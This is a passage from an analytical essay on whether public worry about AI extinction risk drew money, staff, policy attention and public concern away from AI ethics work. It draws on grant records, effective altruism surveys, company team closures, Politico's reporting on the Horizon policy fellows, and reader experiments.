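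Ford made its two largest awards of 2023 in August, three months after the wave of publicity. Foundations can take many months to approve a grant, so Ford may have decided on these before the open letter calling for a pause. If so, they are not evidence of how it reacted. A shift in donors' priorities could also take years to show up in the accounts of an organisation with a multi-year grant.

Three organisations and two foundations are also a very small sample, and all three organisations were well known. A university group working on welfare software might have lost a grant without anyone noticing. Even a complete list would not show what donors would have given if nobody had worried about extinction. ChatGPT made every AI question more urgent, and ethics organisations might have grown much faster without competition from concerns about extinction. A better test would compare these organisations,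 before and after spring 2023, with other digital-rights groups that depend on the same foundations but do not work on AI. If the AI groups fell behind, the distraction claim would gain some support.

In November 2023, on the day Britain's AI safety summit opened, ten foundations promised $200 million for work on AI's present harms. They did this at the height of official interest in catastrophic risk, which is evidence against the simplest version of the claim. Publicity about extinction may have helped by making AI in general look like a problem donors should address. But the foundations set no timetable, and they may have included money they had already planned to spend.

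Whether one cause's gain was the other's loss depends, I think, more on who the donors were than on when they gave. Ford and MacArthur did not pay for the 2015 safety grants, and Musk, Tallinn and Open Philanthropy were not major supporters of fairness research. Karnofsky compared AI risk with farm animal welfare and pandemic preparedness, the other causes that effective altruists favoured. If Open Philanthropy had ignored AI, those causes would probably have received the money, and hardly any of it would have gone to the Algorithmic Justice League. Direct competition for these grants is therefore unlikely, but the two communities may still compete for government money and university posts, where both apply to the same institutions.

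Coefficient Giving's grants since January 2024 are more than 60 times the 2023 awards in the table. The comparison is unfair because it sets a worldwide programme against two foundations' support for three small groups, but ethics researchers still have reason to complain that safety has far richer patrons. The records give little support to the complaint that those patrons took the money from ethics researchers.

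### When donors pay for the story

Donors also fund people who write for the public. *Superintelligence* is an example. Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute, which was spending about $1 million a year shortly before the book appeared. AI Impacts suggests that the book could arguably count as part of the institute's outreach. The institute's donors therefore helped make the book possible, and the book then helped bring in other donors.

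In 2015 the Future of Life Institute made grants and did publicity work. It invited proposals for short courses on AI for journalists, policymakers and philanthropists. None of the 37 grants was mainly for journalists, but one went to a planned summit in Washington on the future of work, whose organiser wanted to counter "typically-alarmist and over-the-top accounts" in the mainstream media. The institute's staff and volunteers also gave interviews, held a dinner for the media and wrote for the *Huffington Post*. In October they relaunched its website to draw more public attention to existential risks. In a year-end review, Conn listed the resulting coverage as an achievement.

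Tegmark, who ran the institute that awarded the grants, published *Life 3.0* in 2017. Russell received a grant to study how machines could learn what humans want, and made that idea the centre of *Human Compatible* in 2019. He was worried about the subject before he received the grant, so the money did not cause his concern. But Bostrom, Tegmark and Russell had all been in Puerto Rico, and the grant programme connected them as donor and recipients, so their books were not three independent warnings.

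Direct spending on publicity was still small. AI Impacts found little outreach work in 2016 because organisations were "stepping carefully" to avoid framing the issues badly. Open Philanthropy, while deciding whether to fund the field, relied on existing popular writing. Its August 2015 report referred readers who wanted to know more to *Superintelligence*, or to two shorter, easier posts by the blogger Tim Urban that largely summarised the book. *Superintelligence* had also helped to change the mind of the foundation's leader.

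Donors later paid for media more openly, as the FTX Future Fund did in 2022 and Coefficient Giving does with Transformer. This money is more likely to affect which subjects get a full-time reporter than to make the reporting wrong. A foundation that pays for several reporters on AI safety will get more articles about AI safety, even if it never asks to see a draft. Reporters who take such money may well criticise the field, as Transformer did in its article on the insularity of AI safety.

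When a donor funds both research and reporting, the two can grow together, which makes it harder to use coverage as evidence of influence. Karnofsky's account is valuable because he names the book, describes what he expected to happen, and explains why the result changed his mind, whereas most grant announcements give only a recipient, a purpose and a sum.

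## Who was hired, and what drew them in

Karnofsky wrote about how the reception of *Superintelligence* changed his mind. Few people who later took jobs in AI safety have left such a record. The closest substitute is a survey, run since 2014, of where effective altruists first heard of the movement. Many of them care most about poverty or animal welfare, so the survey describes one large route into AI safety, not the whole field.

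### How effective altruists found the movement

Rethink Priorities' *How People Get Involved in EA* reports that 1,912 people answered the question in 2020. The table compares their three most common answers with those in *EA Survey 2022* and the 2024 edition. 80,000 Hours is a non-profit that gives career advice.

| First heard through | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Personal contact | 16% | 22.6% | 17.9% |
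| 80,000 Hours | 13% | 13.5% | 15.8% |
| Book, article or blog post | 9% | 13.1% | 12.7% |

In 2024, 111 people named a book as their first contact with the movement. About 30% of them named William MacAskill's *Doing Good Better*, and another 30% named one of two books by the philosopher Peter Singer. All three are about giving to charity effectively. Yudkowsky's long Harry Potter fan fiction came fourth with about five people, though others mentioned it when they chose the LessWrong forum as their answer. No popular book about AI was among the four named most often. Another 136 people first heard of the movement on a podcast, and half of them named Sam Harris's *Making Sense*.

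A book about charity can lead people into AI safety. In earlier editions of the survey, about 60% of respondents who prioritized the long-term future said they had previously put a different cause first. Someone might read Singer on poverty, join a local group, and come to think a few years later that AI matters more. *Doing Good Better* may therefore have led more people into AI safety than its subject suggests, and counting only the people who came in through books about AI would leave them out.

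Books also seem to matter more for keeping people involved than for recruiting them. When respondents to the 2024 survey selected everything that had been important in getting involved, 36% of the highly engaged chose a book, compared with 18% of the less engaged. Across all respondents, 59% chose 80,000 Hours and 45% chose personal contact.

Reading mattered more in the movement's early years. In 2014, 39% of survey respondents had first heard of effective altruism through LessWrong, and by 2024 the figure was below 10%. According to Transformer, many prominent safety researchers regard Yudkowsky's fan fiction and essays as formative in their decision to join the field. Few organisations recruited people early on. People who joined through reading then founded groups and advice services, which were the first point of contact for later recruits.

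The routes also attract different people. In 2024 about a quarter of women had first heard of the movement from someone they knew, compared with 15% of men, while men were more likely to have come through LessWrong, podcasts or the blog Astral Codex Ten. White respondents were more likely than others to call a book important (32% against 21%). *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) cites figures from the same year in which 69% of effective altruists were men and 75% were white. Crawford's 2016 complaint about who was doing the worrying still had some basis, and recruiting through books and blogs probably helped keep the movement mostly male and white.

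Nobody seems to have run a comparable survey of AI ethics researchers. Kleinberg has described trying to fix the problem in ProPublica's data, but individual accounts like this can't show how common that route into the field was.

### Why these answers mislead

Respondents have to choose one answer even when several are true. One first learned what effective altruism was at a conference, which a friend who already knew about it had suggested attending, so "friend" and "conference" would both have been accurate. Someone answering ten years later may also pick the influence that makes the best story, such as a famous book rather than a free lunch at a campus meeting.

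The sample depends on who shares the survey. In 2024, 18.5% of respondents reached the survey through 80,000 Hours. When the analysts excluded these respondents, the share who had first heard of the movement from 80,000 Hours fell from 15.8% to 11.5%. Excluding those who reached the survey through Astral Codex Ten nearly halved that blog's share, from 8.4% to 4.6%.

A bigger problem is that the survey reaches only people who joined. Suppose 100 students read *Superintelligence*, and ten of them would have gone into AI safety anyway. The book persuades six of the other 90 to join, but eight of the ten see it as science fiction and choose other careers. Because of the book, eight students join instead of ten, yet six of those eight could truthfully tell the survey that the book brought them in.

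Some people were put off. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard, told Transformer that academics used to be as suspicious of the field as they would be of someone recruiting for a religion. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh blamed the emphasis on extinction for such losses, but nobody has counted them. A survey of computer science graduates in general, including those who read one of these books and went to work on something else, would be a much better test.

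### Recruitment as a system

Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, whose hypothetical student read *Superintelligence* in a campus group, looked at how the community recruits instead of asking its members. Their study appeared in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. They treat AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge, and they ask what keeps it together. They analysed four sites of this activity:

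- web forums and career advice, where newcomers meet the community and choose jobs
- forecasting, which supplies estimates of how soon powerful AI might arrive
- research papers on AI safety, many of which circulate on the forums
- prize competitions, which offer money for work on the community's questions

The sites reinforce one another. A student who believes a forecast that powerful AI is close has a reason to ask for career advice. That advice may lead to a research job, where the student writes papers for the same forums. Ahmed and her colleagues argue that people trained this way now work in companies, universities and policy organisations, and bring the community's ideas into public debate.

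In one example, a student joins a group first and reads Bostrom there. The group uses the book to turn the student's general interest in ethics into a particular worry about AI. If that order is typical, the book deserves some credit for the student's career, but so do the people who put it on the reading list and the donors who funded the group.

The example is only an illustration, though, and the study doesn't count how many people took each route. It also deliberately excludes AI ethics, so it can't show whether AI safety's methods are unusual. Ethics researchers also have conferences, reading lists and sympathetic foundations. Ahmed had earlier been a researcher at the AI Now Institute, which is on the ethics side, according to Princeton CITP, the university centre where she presented the work.

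The community hardly responded. When someone posted the abstract on one of its main forums, the post drew three comments. One reader found the introduction hard to follow and couldn't find its main point, the poster explained that the paper was someone else's, and the last comment was about formatting.

Insiders largely agree with the description. *Building the field of AI safety*, which encourages people to take up recruiting as a career, attributes some of the field's growth to public interest in AI but much of it to deliberate recruiting and training. The 2024 survey gives rough proportions for effective altruism as a whole, based on 1,196 accounts that analysts coded of how people first heard of the movement. Of these, 31% involved active outreach, such as an advertisement or a campus group. Another 24% involved something the movement's members had made, such as a book or a website, and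 the other 45% involved neither.

More recently the field has had far more applicants than places. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, Transformer reported, and its admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's. One unpublished count suggests that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026, and that many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Because funding limits the number of places, a book that persuades another hundred students to apply will mostly increase the competition. *Superintelligence* appeared when the field was short of people, so each reader it won over made a bigger difference.

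### How many people work on AI safety?

*Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) put the field at about 300 people in technical research and 100 in other work, such as policy. A 2025 update by the same author gives 600 in technical research and 500 in other work. Both sets of figures are in full-time equivalents, so two people who each spend half their time on safety count as one.

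For the update, the author used an AI search tool to help list organisations, visited their websites and estimated how many staff at each worked on safety. The technical list has 70 entries and the other has 45. The estimates add up to 620 people at technical organisations that were still active and 489 at the rest.

The totals are rough, and the technical one is probably too low. The technical list includes Apart Research twice, once with ten people and once with 40. But a member of Russell's centre at Berkeley said that the centre's figure should be about 18, not ten, and that the list misses many Chinese groups and academics who work on safety without calling it that.

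On the policy side it may be lower, because the list includes organizations from both communities. It counts 15 people each at the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which work largely on the effects of AI already in use. It also counts 25 at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, for which the discussion of the 2022 estimate had suggested five as a conservative figure. A researcher at the centre replied that perhaps a quarter of the 25 worked on relevant subjects, which would be about six. Nearly all of the centre's apparent growth came from a change in who counted as working on AI safety.

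The dates are more useful for judging the books' influence. Technical staff numbers grew slowly from 2010 to 2020 and quickly after that. Six of the technical groups on the list date from 2014 to 2016, the years just after *Superintelligence*, and 39 date from 2022 to 2024. Some of the dates are doubtful. For example, the list has Vincent Conitzer's group starting in 2022, although he won a Future of Life Institute grant in 2015. But such errors would not remove so large a difference.

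This timing fits language models and larger grants better than it fits Bostrom's book. The book could have had a delayed effect, since someone who read it as a first-year student in 2015 could have finished a doctorate around 2023. But that person would still have needed an employer, and most of the employers on the list did not exist until there was money to fund them.

### The teams that companies closed

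Meanwhile, technology companies were cutting the teams that studied the harms of their products. Meta closed its Responsible Innovation team in September 2022. Twitter dismissed nearly all of its machine-learning ethics team that November, about a week after Elon Musk bought the company. Microsoft reduced its ethics and society team from about 30 people in 2020 to about seven in October 2022, and closed it in March 2023. In November 2023, Meta broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of its members to generative AI.

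The dates count against treating these cuts as confirmation of the distraction claim. All but the last came before the open letter calling for a pause, and so before extinction became a major news story. Twitter seems to fit the claim best, because Musk had been recommending Bostrom's book since 2014. But he dismissed about half of Twitter's staff at the same time, so the ethics researchers' dismissal needs no special explanation.

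Cost-cutting explains much of the rest. Meta announced 11,000 job cuts in November 2022, and Microsoft announced 10,000 two months later. Competition explains some of it too. In a recorded meeting in October 2022, a Microsoft executive told the ethics team that the company's leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly. Microsoft kept a separate office that sets its rules on responsible AI, and said people in its product teams also did such work. So closing a team doesn't necessarily end the work, but it does remove people whose main job was to raise objections.

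Safety researchers were not protected either. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control systems more capable than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The company dissolved the team in May 2024 after both of its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left. Leike wrote that safety had come second to products. Pressure to release products is a simpler explanation for the losses on both sides than competition between them. If concern about extinction had been taking resources from ethics inside these companies, this team should have benefited most. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks to continue the same work, but ethics researchers had fewer rich employers to turn to.

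Regulation, by contrast, has given companies a reason to hire. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires companies to assess and document the risks of certain systems. A company could hire compliance staff to do this while employing fewer people to ask whether it should build a product at all. An advertisement that mentions "responsible AI" may be for a researcher who studies bias or for a lawyer who reviews compliance documents. New legal duties would therefore explain a rise in such advertisements at least as well as the influence of O'Neil or Crawford would.

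### Politico and the policy fellows

The press took more interest in hiring in Washington. In October 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, which reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen people working on AI policy. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that recruits fellows and pays them while they work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. A 1970 law allows this. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow, and a fourth had one who had come straight from OpenAI.

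Politico's critics made two complaints. The first was that focusing on extinction would distract Congress from addressing bias. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, said that Congress pays so little attention to technology that "we get one shot". The distraction claim is stronger when applied to Congress than to newspapers, because a legislature has limited time.

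The second complaint was about conflicts of interest. Open Philanthropy's main funder, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic, and Karnofsky was married to Anthropic's president. Some experts funded by Open Philanthropy wanted the government to license companies that build advanced AI. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that only a few companies could cope with a licensing system, so it would protect them from competitors.

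Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, answered that such rules would apply only to the most powerful models, so OpenAI and Anthropic would have to pay the costs, while a start-up building something less dangerous would pay nothing. Both arguments can be right, since a licence costs a small company nothing until it tries to catch up with the leaders, and then it may cost too much. One of Anthropic's founders had also publicly opposed licensing that June, which fits poorly with the theory of self-interest. Moskovitz said that any profit from the investment would go to charity.

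Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that the programme pursued no particular policies and did not choose fellows for their views on long-term risk or direct them to particular offices. Politico found an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 saying that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, and that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview.

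The article established who paid whom, but it has weaker evidence that the money changed policy. One senator's office said its fellow had little to do with AI, and another would not say whether its fellow had worked on the senator's licensing plan. The strongest example involved RAND, a think tank that had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that spring. A RAND researcher, Jeff Alstott, sent a licensing proposal to about 40 congressional staff members and later testified to a Senate panel. Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others had underscored his own fright about AI. This shows that the testimony influenced a senator's worries, but not that a bill on discrimination failed as a result.

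Other outlets quickly simplified the story. In *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, published in *Fortune* days later, Lazzaro (2023) wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence", although Politico had found many of the placements on Horizon's own website.

In December, Politico's *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023) described six more AI fellows in Senate offices, placed by the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35% of their funding, and Horizon gave $150,000. Critics again feared that Congress would neglect rules against biased and inaccurate systems, but this time they blamed industry money rather than a belief in extinction risk. Two senators had fellows from both programmes.

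According to Bordelon's article, the association had placed more than 270 other scientists and engineers in Congress and federal agencies that year. Congress had closed its own technology office in 1995 and had little money for permanent experts. At TechCongress, a fellowship that no longer takes corporate money, two thirds of fellows wanted to stay on in Congress, but just under a third could. A donor who offered a free expert in 2023 was therefore likely to find a senator who wanted one, whatever the donor believed about AI.

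### Did the reports affect later appointments?

They did not stop the programme. Horizon's first two groups had 15 and 20 fellows, according to *Want to work on US emerging tech policy*, and it recruited a third for 2024. About two years after Politico's article, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and reported others in the White House and two departments. Many fellows had gone on to permanent jobs. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which recommends the institute to donors, reports that every fellow who finished the programme stayed in policy or public service.

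The Examiner complained mainly about fellows who had worked on restricting exports of advanced chips to China. Unlike Politico, it did not express concern that fellows were distracting Congress from bias. It also reported that some fellows had published essays against the apocalyptic arguments, which supports Zwetsloot's account of how he chose fellows.

Opponents did use links to effective altruism to attack individual appointments. In 2024 the US government was preparing to give Paul Christiano, a co-author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a senior post at its new AI Safety Institute. VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher*, which relied on at least two anonymous sources, reported that staff at NIST, the institute's parent agency, had threatened to resign. Christiano got the job. Politico's articles may have made such objections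 easier to raise, but there is no direct evidence of that.

A later director did lose the post, for a different reason. In 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns as director of the institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*, which cites *The Washington Post*, connects the decision with the government's legal fight against the company and doesn't mention effective altruism. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Fall, his replacement, resigned that July.

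By September 2026 senior officials were attacking effective altruism by name. The Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Nolan and Forlini describe the campaign as a way to discredit concern about AI before it could lead to legislation. The critics in Politico's 2023 coverage had feared that the same network would write rules that suited the leading AI companies, whereas the new critics accused it of obstructing American AI. A civil servant with a background in effective altruism now had reason to expect hostility from both groups, but the dispute with Anthropic and the administration's opposition to regulation are enough to explain the newer hostility without Politico's coverage.

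Congress still has the shortage that made the fellows useful. In October 2026, *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign* (Irwin, 2026) found that no member of the House appeared to employ anyone who worked only on AI. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, was about to become the first to do so.

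## Experiments on readers and the competition for attention

Critics quoted in Politico feared that fellows who worried about extinction would lead Congress to neglect bias. An experiment that randomly assigns what people read can show whether concern about one danger reduces concern about another. Hiring records and surveys of people who chose their own reading can't.

### Does reading about extinction make bias seem less serious?

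In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran the largest test of the distraction claim on ordinary readers. They conducted three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. They registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose them to fit the results.

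Participants in three groups saw five headlines, each with a few lines of opening text. The first group's headlines all presented AI as a threat to humanity, the second's were about immediate harms such as bias, and the third's were about AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ between groups in content but not in style.

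Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The first experiment asked how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this "capability" question mixed up probability and severity, so the second asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. The third asked all three questions.

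The headlines about extinction made people take existential risk more seriously, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted P value |
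| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their P values because they had registered 69 hypotheses. At the usual threshold of 0.05, testing 69 effects that don't exist would produce three or four false findings on average.

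Only one of the seven results suggests distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a result that narrowly missed significance after the adjustment. The third experiment did not replicate this result. Its unadjusted P value of 0.45 implies a 95% interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as 0.42 looks unlikely there. The two results differ by more than would usually happen by chance. Some of the gap may be because each person rated one randomly chosen harm in the second experiment but all of them in the third.

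In the third experiment, people also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, even after reading about extinction. Ordinary readers can evidently worry about both kinds of harm, as Price and Connelly had argued against *Nature*'s editors.

But anyone can rate two risks highly, while a legislature's time is limited. Suppose a legislator rates bias at 8 out of 10 and extinction at 4, and divides 12 days of AI hearings in proportion, so that bias gets eight days. If a series of articles then raises the extinction rating to 6, bias gets just under seven days (12 × 8/14), although the legislator is as worried about it as before. Bias would keep its eight days if the same articles also persuaded the legislator to hold 14 days of hearings instead of 12.

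Hoes and Gilardi's ratings can't distinguish these cases. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on describing AI in human terms, accepts their result as evidence about individuals but considers the effects on funding, expertise and regulation an open question. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes also said that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

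### Experts and longer exposure

A popular account that changes a research field has to influence researchers, who are harder to persuade than the public. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about two thirds of them academics. Each read one of four short texts, chosen at random, which took less than five minutes:

- an excerpt from Stuart Russell on why alignment is difficult
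- a warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy that is mainly about other technologies
- a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher
- a *Wired* article about blocking malicious uses of AI, which doesn't mention extinction and served as the comparison

Before and after reading, the experts rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. The experts found Russell's excerpt the most convincing, but those who read it did not change their views much more than the others.

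The survey could easily have missed a modest effect. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per text if they were evenly divided. Answers to the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated had a standard deviation of 1.19 points on a five-point scale. If answers before and after reading correlated at 0.8, Russell's readers would have had to shift about 0.6 points more than *Wired*'s for the survey to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines shifted public opinion by less than half that much. About 90% of the experts Field contacted never replied, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject or unusually settled in their opinions.

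Field found that experts broadly split between seeing future AI as a tool that people can control and seeing it as an agent that they might not be able to control. Those who saw it as a tool tended to know less of the safety literature. Among all respondents, 63% knew little or nothing about "instrumental convergence", the idea behind Bostrom's claim that almost any goal gives a machine reasons to protect itself. Field suggests that scepticism may come partly from unfamiliarity. Scepticism could also cause the unfamiliarity, since an expert who thinks the danger imaginary has little reason to read about it. The relationship is weak in any case. The correlation between knowing the term and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other.

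Longer exposure seems to have a larger effect, though the evidence is weaker. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes readers' opinions, and found that it made little difference. In the same study, 97 Americans read a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major social harms. Afterwards, they thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence that testing could make AI safe.

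Readers blamed developers for everyday failures, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours, about as much after reading as before. This is some evidence against the fear that talk of catastrophe makes people hold companies less responsible. The result was inconclusive for opinions on whether people might lose control of AI. These findings come from comparing the same readers before and after, without a control group, so answering questions about AI twice could have caused some of the change.

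A live event is even closer to reading a book. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience before and after an hour-long Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, the book's co-author, spoke for 13 minutes. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then presented him with counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the median estimate of the probability that AI would destroy or permanently disempower humanity rose from about 50% to about 70%.

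That jump exaggerates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the median could only move by a whole range at a time. The mean rose by six percentage points, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times. Newcomers changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

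The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who also co-wrote the study. The study had no control group and no question about bias or jobs. Even so, both the event and Field's survey suggest that people with settled views are hard to move. If so, popular accounts are more likely to change a field by bringing in new people than by converting the researchers already there.

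### Which warnings make people want to act?

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested which warnings about AI would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a politician. In October 2025 they wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and showed them to 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

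Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk ranked last overall and last or second-to-last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Weapons of mass destruction, inequality and mental health fell in between. Bias was not a separate theme.

Choosing one message means passing over three others, so the method resembles an editor's decision more closely than Hoes and Gilardi's ratings do. But it measures only relative strength, so a message can come last and still persuade people. The test also didn't examine whether reading about extinction weakens the effect of a message about jobs. Wording mattered too, since a single unpopular message pulled down the average for mental health. Calling a message compelling is also easier than acting on it. In focus groups, people who were anxious about their jobs rarely thought of politics and often felt it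 was up to them to retrain.

The researchers had a practical interest in the answer, because they work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and their paper is a plan for mobilising the public. Seismic's earlier polling had suggested that jobs and relationships were the best themes, so the test confirmed a strategy they favoured. They want to build public support for safety tests, audits and liability rules by talking about everyday harms, and hope that the same rules will later reduce catastrophic risk. This reverses the usual distraction claim, because people who fear extinction are deliberately drawing attention to present harms. Trippenbach and colleagues warn that politicians might respond with something superficial, such as age limits for chatbots, a failure that ethics researchers would recognise.

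### What people searched for

Search records show what people look up on their own, whereas experiments measure reactions to texts that researchers give them. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, searches for "AI extinction" rose from a very low level to a peak in late May 2023, when hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement on the risk of extinction. Britain's safety summit that November had little effect on these searches.

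Someone who works in AI governance, and leans towards the safety side, used Google data from January 2022 onwards to test whether interest in existential risk had reduced interest in other problems. Let X be search interest in existential risk, G interest in AI generally, and Y interest in another topic, such as algorithmic bias. The model is

Y = a + bX + cG + e,

where e stands for everything else that affects Y. G is in the equation because a surge of interest in AI could increase searches for both subjects. If e is unrelated to X, then b is the effect of interest in existential risk on interest in the other topic, in standard deviations.

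| Search topic | Estimated effect (b) | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emily Bender | +0.4 | +0.20 to +0.59 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | +0.06 to +0.49 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to +0.39 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 |
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 |

Of the 14 topics, ten had intervals that included zero, two showed an increase, and two showed a decrease. Taken at face value, these results are evidence against a general loss of interest in present harms, though copyright is the strongest candidate for an exception.

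A hidden common cause could produce any of these estimates, so they are hard to take at face value. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, just before the surge of interest in extinction. The release could have sent some people to articles about extinction and others to Bender's criticism of language models. Searches for AI in general would capture only part of this effect, so b would be positive even if neither interest affected the other. Similarly, a copyright lawsuit in a month with little news about extinction would push the copyright estimate down.

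One result suggests that such errors could be as large as the estimated effect on searches for AI ethics. The model estimates that interest in existential risk *reduced* interest in Paul Christiano, who works on preventing it, by 0.1 standard deviations, which is hard to believe.

Twitter follower counts show a similar pattern. Prominent ethics advocates gained followers at least as fast during and after the surge in spring 2023 as they had before it. Bender, Narayanan and Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal, each had a sudden jump in followers around that time or soon after. Reporters covering extinction may have wanted a critic to quote, which would have given ethics researchers a larger audience. As with the grants to ethics organisations, the growth might have been even faster without the competition. Follower counts also don't measure access to regulators, which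 may matter more to these advocates.

### The distraction argument, step by step

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. In a strong version of the claim, they argue that politicians and the public have limited attention, so any resources devoted to one imagined future must come from another future or from a present problem. They also found that almost none of the papers considered who owns AI's infrastructure or who regulates it.

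The premise about limits is true, but the conclusion needs another one. Divide a fixed amount of attention into E for existential risk, P for AI's present harms and O for everything else. Because the total can't change,

ΔE + ΔP + ΔO = 0.

If E rises by 5 units, P and O together must fall by 5. The entire drop could come from O, such as coverage of cryptocurrency, and P could even grow if extinction stories made editors more interested in AI. To demonstrate distraction, a critic has to show that P fell, or that it would have grown faster without the rise in E.

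Critics have suggested two ways that might happen. Blake Richards and three colleagues argued in the magazine *Noema* in 2023 that people take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so a whole society can end up focusing on the same thing. According to Bristow and colleagues, ethics researchers see the safety side as better coordinated and better at recruiting students and placing sympathisers in influential jobs, and they fear that this lets it set the terms on which governments respond.

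In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) restated the argument as two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has the four effects in the table. The second is that if it has them, it distracts from the real harms of AI today. The conclusion follows if both are true. For each effect, they asked whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from those harms.

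| Alleged effect | Does it exist? | Does talk of existential risk cause it? | Would it distract? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More hype and investment | Yes, funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion | No evidence, and ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Not necessarily, since money could help with both kinds of risk |
| Executives dominate policy debates and ask to regulate themselves | Partly, though academics and campaigners take part too | Probably not, since they already had money and power | It could, but companies in other industries do the same |
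| Companies steer discussion towards future risks | Limited evidence | Doubtful, since companies also try to restrict talk of risk | Somewhat, if they play down current harms |
| Politicians legislate for future AI | Mostly not, since California passed laws on deepfakes | Doubtful, since its governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk | In principle |

Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the claims of distraction are largely unsupported, but accept that there may be some. A company worried about bias, for example, might focus on cleaning its training data, which could do little to prevent a catastrophe.

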